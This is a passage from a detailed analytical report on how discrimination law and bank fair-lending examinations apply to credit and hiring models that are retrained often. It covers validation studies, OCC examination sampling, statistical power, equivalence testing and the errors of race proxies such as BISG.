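When the plaintiff has shown a disparity, the employer usually defends its test with a validation study, which measures whether scores predict performance. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a North Carolina paper mill had used one aptitude test since the late 1950s and another since 1963. It commissioned its study in 1971, four months before the trial. An industrial psychologist spent half a day at the mill and designed the study for its managers to run. They compared the test scores of 105 employees, four of them Black, with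 how their supervisors ranked them. The correlation was statistically significant in some job groups but not in others.

The Supreme Court found the study inadequate for several reasons. It covered experienced workers, mostly in senior jobs and nearly all white, while the mill gave the tests to younger applicants with little experience, many of whom were not white. It did not examine what skills each job needed, so nobody could tell whether the results applied to jobs outside the study. One test came in two supposedly interchangeable forms, but in four job groups only one form gave a significant result. The supervisors had also received vague instructions. The Court added that judges should look very carefully at a study that the employer controls and carries out just before trial.

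The Court did not reject the study merely because the mill commissioned it years after introducing the tests. On this approach, a study could justify a test only if it covered the right people, but it could be done after the test was introduced. The mill also claimed to have validated its earlier tests when it introduced them, but it had kept no record and its managers remembered only the outlines. The Court gave this claim no weight. A lender would likewise be studying the wrong people if it defended this year's model with a study of borrowers approved under an older cutoff. Two versions of a model that the developer considers "interchangeable" may still predict differently for some groups, as the two forms of the test did.

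The Uniform Guidelines set no expiry date for validity studies. Under Section 5K, whether a study is outdated depends on all the circumstances, including the kind of study and any changes in the job and the labour market. A five-year-old study of a stable job may therefore be good enough, while a one-year-old study may be outdated if the employer has since begun to recruit from a different population. The section does not specify how large a change must be to make a study outdated.

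The legal force of the Guidelines is uncertain in 2026. They were still in effect on 9 June, when the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion against them and called their rules on validation studies unlawful. The Office holds that an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. It also presumes that tests are job related, so the age of a study would hardly ever matter. Employers should check whether the EEOC has since withdrawn the Guidelines. Even if it has, *Albemarle* still binds the lower courts. In that 1975 case the Court gave an earlier version of the Guidelines "great deference", which courts no longer owe to an agency's reading of a statute. But it also relied on the testing profession's own standards, which likewise call for a study of people like those who will take the test.

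An employer whose validation study is outdated may not have to stop using the test immediately. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court noted that the trial court could authorise provisional use while the employer carried out a new validation. Courts could do the same for a model that has changed since its last study, provided a new study is under way.

### An alternative available at the time

The alternative practice must have existed when the employer could have adopted it, because an employer cannot "refuse" a model that has not been built. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court said the plaintiff's task is to show that other tests, without a similar racial effect, would also serve the employer's interest in efficient and trustworthy work. The Office of Legal Counsel calls for specific evidence that the alternative is available and equally effective.

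Frequent retraining can make it both harder and easier to prove that a lender refused a better alternative. A plaintiff who compares an alternative with last year's model, as Upstart's monitor did, may find that the lender has already replaced that model. But a lender that retrains every month also has twelve chances a year to adopt a different model with little extra effort. If it received evidence of a better alternative in April and then retrained the old design in May and June, the plaintiff can point to two dated refusals. If the lender received no such evidence, the plaintiff has to argue that it should have looked for an alternative itself, which is a weaker basis for claiming a refusal.

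### One practice or twelve?

None of these cases involved a test that changed every month. Chicago used the same scores and cutoff throughout. A lender or employer that retrains its model monthly produces new weights each time. The plaintiff has to identify the "particular practice" that caused the disparity, so it matters a good deal whether a court treats a year of monthly models as one practice or twelve.

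Suppose a lender approves 25 of the 50 applications it receives each month from a protected group, and 60% of those from the control group. If the control group's rate is the benchmark, as the labour market was in *Hazelwood*, the lender should approve about 30 of the 50. The standard deviation is 3.5, so the monthly shortfall is 1.4 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Over a year, the lender approves 300 of 600 applicants when the benchmark predicts 360. The standard deviation is now 12, so the shortfall is five standard deviations. If the lender uses a new model version each month, the plaintiff has strong statistical evidence if the twelve versions count as one practice, but only weak evidence against each version if they count separately.

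The defendant's best argument is that pooling hides which versions caused the disparity. Two bad versions may account for a disparity over the whole year, and the plaintiff would be blaming the other ten for it. Since 1989 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to isolate the specific practice responsible, and a model with different weights is arguably a different practice. Williams (2018) reads *Inclusive Communities* as requiring a policy rather than a one-time event, so a defendant in a housing case can also argue that a version that ran for 30 days looks more like a single event. This argument is weaker in employment law. In a case about layoffs by a city agency, the D.C. Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, held that Title VII does not exempt the methods an employer uses to choose whom to lay off, even though a layoff may happen only once.

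The plaintiff's best argument is that the practice is the employer's continuing use of a model built from certain inputs, trained towards a certain goal and applied with a certain cutoff, and that monthly retraining is a routine part of it. *Lewis* helps because the Supreme Court treated the exclusion of applicants who scored below 89 as one practice that the city used many times, and it rejected the idea that an automatic consequence of an earlier decision cannot be unlawful. Title VII also allows a plaintiff to challenge a decision-making process as a whole if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". A plaintiff could argue that this is true of a machine-learned model whose inputs interact, although the rule concerns the parts of a process and not its successive versions.

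One ruling on an algorithmic tool gives this side some support. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants over 40 allege that screening tools from Workday, a software company, disadvantaged them because of their age. Workday objected that they had applied for many jobs at many employers. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide since September 2020. She treated Workday's use of an AI system to recommend applicants as a common policy. The ruling came at an early procedural stage with a low standard of proof, and it did not settle whether the system had a disparate impact.

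The plaintiff has the better argument when the employer keeps the same inputs, training goal and cutoff and only feeds in newer data. The defendant has the better argument when an update changes one of those three and the disparity appears or disappears at that point.

| Issue | If all versions are one practice | If each version is a separate practice |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical evidence | The plaintiff can pool the year's decisions | The plaintiff needs enough decisions under each version |
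| A test or validation study from January | It may still help to defend the June version | It defends the January version only |
| A disparity that begins with the March update | The good months before March dilute it | The plaintiff can challenge the decisions from March onwards |
| An alternative that the lender rejected in January | The rejection may count all year | The plaintiff must show that it would have matched later versions |

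A lender may try to break up the plaintiff's figures by arguing that its model was twelve separate practices over the year, one for each month. It then can't use its January test as a defence in June. If the plaintiff argues instead that the model was one practice all year, the lender's good months count in the total, unless *Teal* allows a separate claim about the bad months.

Courts can decide whether two versions of a model are one practice by comparing their decisions instead of their weights. If someone kept the March and June versions, an expert can run both on the same applicants. If both versions refuse nearly the same people, a court has good reason to treat them as one practice. If June's version refuses many people whom March's would have approved, and most of those people belong to the protected group, the plaintiff should challenge the update itself.

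## Examining a lender's scoring model step by step

Suppose the example lender is a national bank that makes home loans, and its 4,000 control and 600 protected applications are all it received in one year. The OCC, which supervises the bank, can conduct a fair lending examination to check whether it discriminated that year. OCC examiners use a January 2023 booklet of the agency's handbook, which adapts the 2009 procedures of the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve Board, OTS and NCUA. Since the OCC removed the booklet's references to disparate impact in July 2025, examiners have used it only to look for disparate treatment. The OCC announced no new version in its 2026 bulletins up to 2 December.

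### Choosing what to examine

Examiners write a fair lending risk assessment of every bank in each supervisory cycle. They judge how much risk of discrimination each product carries, how well the bank controls that risk and whether the risk is rising. The OCC tells them that risk may rise when a bank adopts a new product, underwriting method or data source, and that scoring systems based on machine learning generally carry the highest risk. Each year the OCC also screens the data that mortgage lenders must report by law to find banks that need a closer look.

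The examiners then choose one or more "focal points". A focal point combines a loan product, a market, a decision centre, a time period, a protected group and its control group, and an outcome such as refusal or price. For example, examiners might look at refusals of Black applicants for home purchase loans in Ohio during 2025. The definition does not include the model version, though examiners could pick a period that matches a particular version. They normally use the 12 months before the examination, but if the annual screening led them to the bank, they use the same year of data as the screening. An examination in late 2026 may therefore concern decisions made in 2025 by a model that has since been replaced.

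Examiners should not normally choose a focal point with fewer than five refusals in the protected group or fewer than 20 approvals in the control group. They can make an exception if the pattern is striking, for example if a bank approved almost all of 100 white applicants and refused all four Black applicants.

Earlier evidence can shorten the work. Under the 2009 procedures, examiners may rely on the previous examination's report after confirming that the bank's structure, products, policies and risks have not changed. A bank can also offer its own analysis of its loan records, which regulators call a self-evaluation. (The results of a "self-test", which creates new data, are generally privileged.) The OCC gives examiners twelve questions about a self-evaluation, and the more they can answer yes to, the more of their own work they can skip. The questions include whether the loans are less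 than two years old, whether the analysis covered the same product and protected group as the examination, and whether the data were accurate, which examiners check on a 10% sample.

None of the twelve questions covers whether the bank still uses the same model. A bank that has retrained its model six times could meet the two-year limit with an analysis of the original version. Examiners should ask which version made the decisions in the analysis, and treat the analysis as they would an old examination report.

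### Requests, data checks and interviews

The examiners send the bank a request letter at least a month, and ideally 45 days, before they start. They ask for the lending policies in force during the period, any changes to them, and a description of any scoring system, including the date of its last independent validation.

The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* (2009) has the most useful requests for examining a model that changes. Examiners ask for "any action taken to revalidate or re-calibrate any model or scorecard" during the period, and the reasons for it. Recalibrating a model means adjusting it so that its scores match recent repayment. They also ask for every cutoff the bank used, the reasons for each one and any changes. The OCC kept both requests and added questions, including whether the developer used machine learning and whether the bank estimates any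 of the applicants' data.

With complete answers, an examiner can draw up a timeline of the model's versions and assign each application to a version by its decision date. The timeline may still have gaps. A bank may not count routine retraining as recalibration, so the examiner should ask specifically about retraining. When a bank relies on a score from a credit bureau, examiners usually do not look into the bureau's methods, so they may never learn that the bureau changed its formula.

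Next, the examiners verify the data. For a mortgage lender, they compare a sample of entries in its loan register with the loan files, ideally two to three months before they visit. If errors would undermine the analysis, the lender has to correct them first. When a model has changed during the year, the examiners need to check decision dates as carefully as incomes and races, because a wrong date can match an application to the wrong version of the model.

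Every examination includes an interview with the bank's underwriters or equivalent staff. The OCC's interview guide contains questions about machine learning, the share of applications that the system decides automatically, and who may override it. Examiners also ask whether any policy changed during the period and whether the change would "preclude combining the data for the entire time period". That question addresses the main difficulty with a changing model, but the bank answers it first, so an examiner should check the answer against the list of recalibrations and cutoffs. The guide's questions about the bank's electronic records cover items such as product names, loan officers and override codes, but not the model version, so the examiner has to add a question about it.

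### Comparing files by hand

After the interviews, the examiners compare how the bank treated similar applicants by reading files or using a statistical model. The table shows how many files they should read. The 2009 appendix and the OCC's booklet use the same numbers.

| Decision | Group | Files available | Minimum to read | Maximum to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse | Protected, refused | 5–50 | All | 50 |
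| | | 51–150 | 51 | 100 |
| | | Over 150 | 75 | 150 |
| | Control, approved | 20–50 | 20 | 5 × protected sample, up to 50 |
| | | 51–250 | 51 | 5 × protected sample, up to 125 |
| | | Over 250 | 100 | 5 × protected sample, up to 300 |
| Price and terms | Protected, approved | 5–25 | All | 25 |
| | | 26–100 | 26 | 50 |
| | | Over 100 | 50 | 75 |
| | Control, approved | 20–50 | 20 | 5 × protected sample, up to 50 |
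| | | 51–250 | 40 | 5 × protected sample, up to 75 |
| | | Over 250 | 60 | 5 × protected sample, up to 100 |

The example lender refused 300 protected applicants and approved 2,400 control applicants. Its examiners would read 75 to 150 of the refusals and 100 to 300 of the approvals, and more if the bank looked risky or its compliance programme was weak. In practice, though, they would probably ask the OCC's economists for a statistical model, as they should when there are substantially more files than the maximum sample. Comparing files by hand remains the main method for smaller lenders and a check on the statistics for larger ones.

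The examiners look for differences in how the bank treated applicants, not whether it made the right decision about any one of them. They set aside the hopeless refusals and easy approvals and focus mainly on "marginal" applicants, who were neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. For each reason the bank gave for refusing people, they rank the refused protected applicants by how close they came to qualifying and use the closest as the benchmark. Any approved control applicant who was no better qualified than the benchmark is an "overlap", which the bank has to explain.

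When examiners compare applicants, they have to account for the help each one received. In the OCC's example, a bank counted a control applicant's short-term overtime, which lowered the applicant's debt-to-income ratio to 42%. It refused a protected applicant whose ratio was 46% but would have been 41% with overtime included. The examiner should use 41% in the comparison and ask why the bank raised overtime with only one of them.

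When a score decides most applications, examiners focus on the points where people can still intervene. One is the override, in which staff refuse an applicant who met the cutoff or approve one who did not. Examiners check whether the reasons for approving low-scoring control applicants also applied to protected applicants with equal or better scores. Staff may also have helped some applicants before scoring, for instance by correcting an error in a credit report. To detect this, examiners compare 50 refused protected applicants just below the cutoff with 50 approved control applicants just above it.

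A change in the cutoff complicates both checks. Suppose the bank used a cutoff of 640 until June and 660 afterwards. In February it approved a control applicant with a score of 630 as an exception, and in October it refused a protected applicant with 650. The protected applicant had the better score, but both were 10 points short of the cutoff at the time. If the bank also retrained the model in June, the two scores may not measure the same risk. The examiner can compare applicants fairly only by matching them within each model version or by scoring them all with the same version.

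### Four versions in one sample

Suppose the example lender updated its model every quarter. Each version scored 1,000 control applicants and approved 600 of them. Versions 1, 2 and 4 each approved 81 of 150 protected applicants, but version 3 approved only 57.

| Version | Protected applicants | Approved | Refused | Adverse impact ratio | Approval gap (points) | Refusals expected in a random sample of 75 |
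|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 81 | 69 | 0.90 | 6 | 17 |
| 2 | 150 | 81 | 69 | 0.90 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 150 | 57 | 93 | 0.63 | 22 | 23 |
| 4 | 150 | 81 | 69 | 0.90 | 6 | 17 |
| Whole year | 600 | 300 | 300 | 0.83 | 10 | 75 |

The yearly figures are the same as before and do not single out version 3. Each of the four versions made roughly 75 of the 300 refusals, so a random sample of 75 would contain about 23 refusals from version 3. The 100 control approvals would include about 25 from each version. The same version would therefore have scored both people in only one in four of the possible pairs. The bank could explain away many overlaps in the other pairs by pointing out that its model had changed.

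The sample could also miss a fault. If staff wrongly overrode version 3 in four protected applicants' cases, a random sample of 75 of the 300 refusals would miss all four about 31% of the time. The OCC reduces this risk by telling examiners to include all recorded overrides and to look for marginal files before picking any at random. Unrecorded interventions, such as help with an applicant's paperwork, would not be on the override list. Missing such a case matters because examiners must treat any clear instance of possible disparate treatment as a potential violation, even if the comparison involves only two files.

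Making each version a separate focal point would remedy this, but the examiner would have to read many more files. Every version has more than 50 protected refusals and more than 250 control approvals, so under the table the examiner needs at least 51 refusal files and 100 approval files for each. Across four versions that makes 204 refusals and 400 approvals, compared with 75 and 100 for the pooled sample. The examiner can reduce the reading by first calculating approval rates for each version from the electronic data, and then reading files mainly from the version that stands out. Here the examiner could read all 93 of version 3's refusals and still stay below the limit of 150.

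The OCC already requires something similar for loan prices. When examiners compare interest rates and fees, they should group loans by dates when the bank's practice was the same, such as while one rate sheet was in effect. When they compare approvals and refusals, they should match files on product, location, debt ratio, credit score and other features, but the list of features in the OCC's booklet includes neither the date nor the model version. Grouping by date would work equally well for scoring models.

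### What file comparison misses

File comparison is good at finding inconsistent human judgement. If a loan officer counts overtime for white applicants and ignores it for Black applicants, the files will probably show it. But file comparison cannot show a problem with a rule that the bank applies to everyone. Under the OCC's guidance, two applicants are not comparable if they differ in the attributes that a scoring system uses, provided that the score alone decides, staff treated everyone alike before scoring, and the system is lawful. Suppose version 3 gave a protected applicant 635 and a control applicant 645, with a cutoff of 640. The examiner would have no grounds to object to that pair. If all 93 refusals followed the cutoff, the examiner could read every file and find no disparate treatment, although version 3's adverse impact ratio was 0.63.

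Until July 2025 an examiner could have pursued such a disparity further. The references to disparate impact that the OCC struck out had covered:

- its definition, with examples such as refusing to adjust non-taxable income upwards, which may exclude elderly and disabled applicants;
- the steps for raising a disparate impact with the bank's managers;
- advice on the higher risk of disparate impact from machine learning and new kinds of data;
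- a practical test with five conditions for deciding whether a policy needed more scrutiny.

The conditions closely resembled the steps of proof in a disparate impact lawsuit, and the OCC had noted that the policy under review could be a credit scoring model. An examiner could have applied the test to version 3, asked the bank to justify the update and asked whether version 2 would have worked just as well.

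A letter to the OCC, FDIC and NCUA, published by the Senate Banking Committee, argues that discrimination often goes undetected unless someone independent analyses a lender's results afterwards. It says most cases of discriminatory conduct are identified because the agencies require lenders to review their policies for disparate outcomes. But even in their 2009 procedures, the five agencies asked examiners only to recognise and follow up signs of disparate impact, not to plan examinations around it.

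Examiners can still treat the fall in version 3's approval rate as a reason to check that update for disparate treatment. For example, they could look for a protected characteristic or a proxy for one among its inputs, or for different cutoffs for different groups.

### Statistical modelling

For a large lender, the OCC's economists estimate how much each factor contributed to the bank's decisions. A simple version of such a model is:

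Probability of approval = a + b × protected + c × score + d × debt ratio + …

"Protected" is 1 for the protected group and 0 for the control group. The number b is the difference in approval rates that remains after the regression accounts for the bank's own criteria. If b is clearly negative, protected applicants were approved less often than control applicants with the same qualifications, and the bank has to explain why. If a score and cutoff alone decided every case, and the regression represents them correctly, b will be close to zero even if the score itself is unfair. File comparison has the same limitation.

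Economists may leave out a factor that influenced the bank, so the OCC has examiners read some files to look for omissions and data errors. The economists should then update the model if they can. If they cannot, they judge its reliability by asking whether the missing factor is highly correlated with the protected characteristic, strongly affects the outcome, and has a systematic effect. A factor that examiners want to add must come legitimately from the bank's policies and occur systematically enough to justify the change. The OCC warns examiners not to dismiss a statistical result merely because of what they saw in a few files.

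The reason for asking about both correlation and effect is that their product determines the error. In a simple case with one missing factor:

Estimated gap = real gap + (reduction in approvals from the missing factor) × (share of protected applicants it affected − share of control applicants it affected)

Suppose an update at another bank cut everyone's approval rate from 70% to 50%, and 70% of the year's protected applicants applied after the update, compared with 40% of control applicants. The approval rate for the year is 56% for the protected group and 62% for the control group. The 6-point gap comes entirely from the timing of the applications, since both groups had the same chance of approval at any given time. Economists who leave the model version out of their analysis would wrongly attribute the gap to the applicants' race. The OCC reduces this risk by having examiners tell the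 economists about any policy changes during the period.

However, the OCC's test would be misleading for the example lender. All four versions scored the same mix of applicants, so the version is not correlated with race, and adding it to the model as a factor would leave the average gap at 10 points. The economists would find the problem only if they estimated a separate gap for each version. Version 3's approvals fall 5.5 standard deviations short of the number expected at the control group's 60% approval rate, and each other version's fall 1.5 short, by the method the Supreme Court used in *Hazelwood*. The economists should be similarly careful with scores. A 650 from one version may represent a different risk from a 650 under the next, so a single "score" factor for the whole year can mix two different measures.

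### When the bank says its standards changed

The examiners ask the bank to explain any apparent differences in treatment. Suppose they find that it refused a protected applicant in August but approved a slightly weaker control applicant in February, and the bank replies that it tightened its standards in June. Under the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix*, the examiners should ask for actual transactions showing that the bank applied its standards consistently to both groups in each period. The appendix's advice on strict and lenient branches suggests that the bank should produce records of protected applicants whom it approved before June on similar qualifications, and of control applicants whom it refused afterwards.

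This is the procedures' clearest rule for a change partway through an examination, and it rightly makes the bank prove that it applied its standards consistently both before and after the change. But a bank could satisfy it with a new standard that excluded far more protected applicants, as long as it applied that standard to everyone. The rule is also less demanding than the one for branches, which requires the bank to show that the strict and lenient branches served similar proportions of the protected group. An examiner should make the same comparison between the periods before and after the change. If the bank tightened its standards just as more protected applicants began to apply, its reasons for the new cutoff deserve close reading.

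The bank may instead blame a mistake, such as using the wrong cutoff for two weeks. In 2009 examiners could accept an employee's reasonable misunderstanding of a standard even if the bank had no transactions showing that the misunderstanding affected both groups. The OCC dropped that allowance in its booklet. A bank's best response is now to show that the mistake affected both groups in proportion to their numbers among otherwise comparable applicants.

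The OCC's guidance on evaluating lenders' responses to evidence of a disparity, including the claim that standards changed, does not apply when the evidence comes from statistical analysis. In those cases, examiners consult the OCC's economists and lawyers. Large lenders with automated models are the most likely to face statistical evidence and to change their standards often, yet the rule about changed standards does not govern their defence in such cases. The economists have to account for the change themselves, ideally with a separate estimate of the disparity for each version of the model.

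### Conclusion or referral

Before the examiners reach a conclusion, they discuss their preliminary findings with the bank's managers. The OCC wants at least two examiners at any such discussion, with questions and answers in writing. The examiners record every explanation the bank gives so they can see whether its account changes.

A legitimate reason counts only if the bank relied on it at the time. For an automated decision, the reason must come from the model version used that day. If the bank runs an old application through its current model and gets another refusal, that does not explain the original decision. If the bank did not keep the old version, it needs other records from the time, such as the score, the cutoff and the reasons it gave the applicant.

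If the examiners find the explanations inadequate, they consult the OCC's lawyers about citing a violation. The credit statute requires the OCC to refer a bank it supervises to the Justice Department when it has reason to believe the bank engaged in a "pattern or practice" of discrimination. Isolated or accidental incidents do not amount to a pattern or practice, but repeated or institutionalised conduct almost always does. The bank need not have discriminated every time or harmed many people. The OCC must also notify the housing department of some suspected violations that it does not refer to the Justice Department.

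A short-lived model version can therefore still lead to a referral. If version 3 had used a higher cutoff for Black applicants, the bank could not call its refusals isolated incidents just because the version ran for three months, because the model would have applied the discriminatory rule to every Black applicant it scored.

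## What one fairness test can establish

The example lender's adverse impact ratio of 0.833 depends partly on who happened to apply. A different group of 600 protected applicants would have produced a somewhat different ratio, even with the same model and cutoff.

### The range around 0.833

A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the ratio. The usual method works on the ratio's logarithm, written ln, and then converts the result back:

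Standard error of ln(ratio) = √[(1 − p₁) ÷ (n₁ × p₁) + (1 − p₂) ÷ (n₂ × p₂)]

95% interval = ratio × e^(±1.96 × standard error)

Here p₁ and n₁ are the protected group's approval rate and number of applicants, and p₂ and n₂ are the control group's. The standard error is the typical size of chance variation in the estimate. For the example lender it is √(0.5 ÷ 300 + 0.4 ÷ 2,400) = 0.043, so the interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.91. If an analyst drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying ratio. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives an interval for the ratio without taking logarithms. For this lender, that method gives nearly the same range, 0.76 to 0.90.

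The interval excludes 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole disparity. But it includes both 0.80 and 0.90, so the data are consistent with a lender that fails the four-fifths rule and with one that meets the stricter 0.90 threshold Relman Colfax used for Upstart. More control applicants would hardly narrow the interval, because the 600 protected applicants account for about 91% of the variance.

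The model adds no randomness, since the same application always gets the same decision. This doesn't change the formula above, where the randomness comes from who applied, but it does affect the regressions economists run on a lender's decisions. Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that the usual standard errors treat whatever a regression doesn't explain as random noise. When an algorithm sets the outcome, the unexplained part is only the difference between the algorithm's real formula and the regression's simpler one.

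Recalculating the standard errors for car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois insurers changed some of them by a factor of up to 2.6, in both directions. The usual test for proxy discrimination flagged none of the insurers, while the corrected test flagged 16. The data compared zip codes rather than individual drivers, so the example is better evidence about the formula than about any one insurer. An examiner who receives a regression of automated decisions should still ask how the economists calculated its standard errors.

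### What the test would miss

A test's power is its chance of detecting a disparity of a given size. Suppose the lender's true ratio fell to 0.75, and an analyst tested whether it was below 0.80, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if the ratio were exactly 0.80. With 600 protected and 4,000 control applicants, the observed ratio would have to be below about 0.74 to be significant. With a true ratio of 0.75, that would happen only about 39% of the time. The table gives the power for other ratios and sample sizes, with the control group's approval rate fixed at 60%.

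| True ratio | 150 protected, 1,000 control | 600 protected, 4,000 control | 2,400 protected, 16,000 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 9% | 14% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.70 | 38% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 0.65 | 63% | 99% | Over 99% |

Each quarterly model version in the examination example had a sample of the smallest size. At that size, the test would miss a version with a true ratio of 0.75 about five times in six.

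An analyst can also work backwards from the desired power to the sample size. Huang and Hooker give a formula that scales up from an earlier sample:

Sample needed = earlier sample × [(1.645 + 0.842) × standard error ÷ distance from the threshold]²

The values 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. On the log scale, 0.75 is 0.065 away from 0.80, and the standard error at a ratio of 0.75 is 0.047. To distinguish the two ratios with that false alarm rate and power, the lender would need about 1,960 protected applicants and 13,100 control applicants, more than three times as many as it has. According to *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023), auditors have had too little guidance on planning for power. When a report finds "no significant disparity" without stating the test's power, the sample may simply have been too small to detect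 one.

### Making the lender prove the disparity is small

The usual test assumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls this the optimist's model and compares it to the presumption of innocence. The pessimist's model assumes unfairness and requires data to rule it out. Drug regulators have long used this second approach, called equivalence testing, to check that a generic medicine works like the original.

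Huang and Hooker apply equivalence testing to fairness. The regulator first sets a tolerance band, such as ratios from 0.80 to 1.25. The model passes if the 90% interval lies wholly inside the band and fails if it lies wholly outside. Any other result counts as insufficient information, and the model does not pass. The example lender's 90% interval runs from 0.78 to 0.89, so its test is inconclusive.

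With these sample sizes and 2,400 control approvals, the lender would pass if it approved at least 309 of the 600 protected applicants without exceeding the upper limit, and fail if it approved 266 or fewer. It approved 300, which falls in the inconclusive range of 267 to 308.

Under this method, compliant lenders are more likely to fail if they are small. A lender of this size would pass about 91% of the time if its true ratio were 0.90, but only about 42% of the time if it were 0.85, although both ratios comply. With millions of applications, an equivalence test will confirm that a trivial gap is trivial, whereas a conventional test will flag it as significant.

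The appropriate test depends on who has to prove what. A plaintiff in a disparate impact case must first show a disparity, so the conventional test suits that step. A lender that presents its January snapshot as evidence of compliance makes a positive claim, so it should have to pass an equivalence test. If a non-significant result were enough, the lender would benefit from having little data.

### Race estimated from names and addresses

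Most lenders outside the mortgage market have no record of applicants' race because the law generally bars them from asking for it. The standard method of estimating it is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone with the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

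P(race r | surname, area) = P(r | surname) × P(area | r) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. An applicant with that surname lives in an area that contains four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.4 × 4) ÷ (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 73%. The formula assumes that, within each race, surnames are unrelated to addresses. Relatives who share a surname and live near each other violate that assumption.

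According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG gets the race of 15.1% of Florida voters wrong and often labels members of minorities in affluent areas as white. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version that also uses first names. Among 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, it labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as white and correctly identified only 65% of them as Black. The paper also reports 74% accuracy for Black voters, but that is the share of people labelled Black who were Black.

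Errors like these can hide a violation. Suppose the example lender's true ratio is 0.75, and the method labels a third of the protected applicants as control and 5% of the control applicants as protected. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the groups labelled protected and control have approval rates of 50% and 59.25%, and the measured ratio is 0.84. The confidence interval would be centred on that figure, because its formula assumes the labels are correct. Collecting more applications would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

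In practice the errors are related to income and neighbourhood, so they can also exaggerate a gap. In the North Carolina data, Black voters faced car insurance premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters by reported race, but $3.42 higher by estimated race. Mislabelling alone would have shrunk the gap to $1.71, but the errors were also related to the racial and economic make-up of zip codes, which was related to premiums. For small-business loans, however, *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that errors in estimated race cut the measured racial gap in approval rates by 43%.

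Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, compared seven methods of inferring race on 267,212 pandemic relief loans to business owners who had reported their race. Every method undercounted Black owners and overcounted white ones. Depending on the method, the estimated racial gaps in borrowing from online lenders were too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

The way analysts use the probabilities also matters. Many weight each decision by them, so the applicant above counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) tested this on 54,248 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, where the true ratio of Black to white approval rates was 0.869. Weighting typically missed by 10.6 percentage points in the direction of equality, which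 would put the estimated ratio near 0.97. A regression of decisions on the probabilities, with a starting racial mix adjusted for applicants' incomes, reduced the error to 2.2 points.

That comparison favours the regression. The data contained no surnames, so three researchers who work for the vendor Stratyfy generated them in a way that met the regression's assumptions. The regression requires that names and addresses affect approval only through race. It did worse than weighting in a separate simulation where living in one area changed approval rates by about 30 points. A correction by McCartan and Fisher that relies on surnames reduced errors by up to 84% in North Carolina voter data. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that it closely tracked gaps between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers but did worse for Asian borrowers.

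No method of estimating race is reliable enough for an examiner to accept a ratio of 0.82 or 0.84 as clearly above 0.80. A lender that also makes mortgages can check its method on its mortgage applicants, as the CFPB did, because it has their reported race. But mortgage applicants tend to be better off than other borrowers, so the errors may differ for credit cards.

### Repayment that nobody observes

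The example lender's 7.5-point gap in approval rates among people who would repay depends on the assumption that 450 of its 600 protected applicants would repay. The lender observed that 270 of the 300 protected applicants it approved repaid, but it has to assume that 180 of the 300 it refused would have done so. If only 130 of the refused applicants would have repaid, the approval rate among protected applicants who would repay is 270 ÷ 400 = 67.5%, the same as the control group's rate, and the gap disappears.

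Without an assumption about how many refused applicants would have repaid, the number in each group could be anywhere from none to all. The protected group's approval rate among people who would repay could then be anywhere from 47% to 100%, and the control group's from 57% to 100%. A report on error rates in lending is only as reliable as its estimate for refused applicants, so it should explain that estimate and show how the result changes under other estimates. Outsiders have even less information, because the public mortgage data contain no default outcomes.

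Groups approved under the same standard can default at different rates, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues explain in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*. Analysts who instead compare default rates among approved borrowers can therefore be misled when they infer that a group with fewer defaults faced a stricter standard. Suppose a lender predicts risk perfectly and approves everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If most approved control applicants have a 2% risk and most approved protected applicants an 8% risk, the groups will default at different rates under that single cutoff.

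Coots and colleagues compare profits instead, since a lender that prices risk accurately should earn similar returns from each group. On 79,251 three-year loans that a large US online platform made in 2019, the annual return was 7.7% for Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They conclude that the model underestimated Black borrowers' risk and so gave them relatively favourable terms. The platform had estimated race with BISG, so the errors described above apply here too. Coots and colleagues also acknowledge that the profit test cannot detect a lender that rejects some minority applicants at random and treats the rest fairly.

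### Waiting for defaults

Even for approved applicants, a lender learns the outcome late. A lender that counts someone as a good borrower after a year without default has to wait a year to classify anyone, and the last outcomes on a three-year loan may take three years. If the example lender uses a one-year wait, an error-rate test it runs in December 2026 can cover only people who borrowed by December 2025. If it updates its model every quarter, at least four newer versions may have made decisions since then.

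The same delay appears in the platform's data. Coots and colleagues measured profits on the 2019 loans, but their data on both approved and refused applicants came from 2021 to 2023. A lender can shorten the wait by counting early missed payments, but the borrowers who miss a payment in month three are not always the ones who default in year two.

### Many groups and many measures

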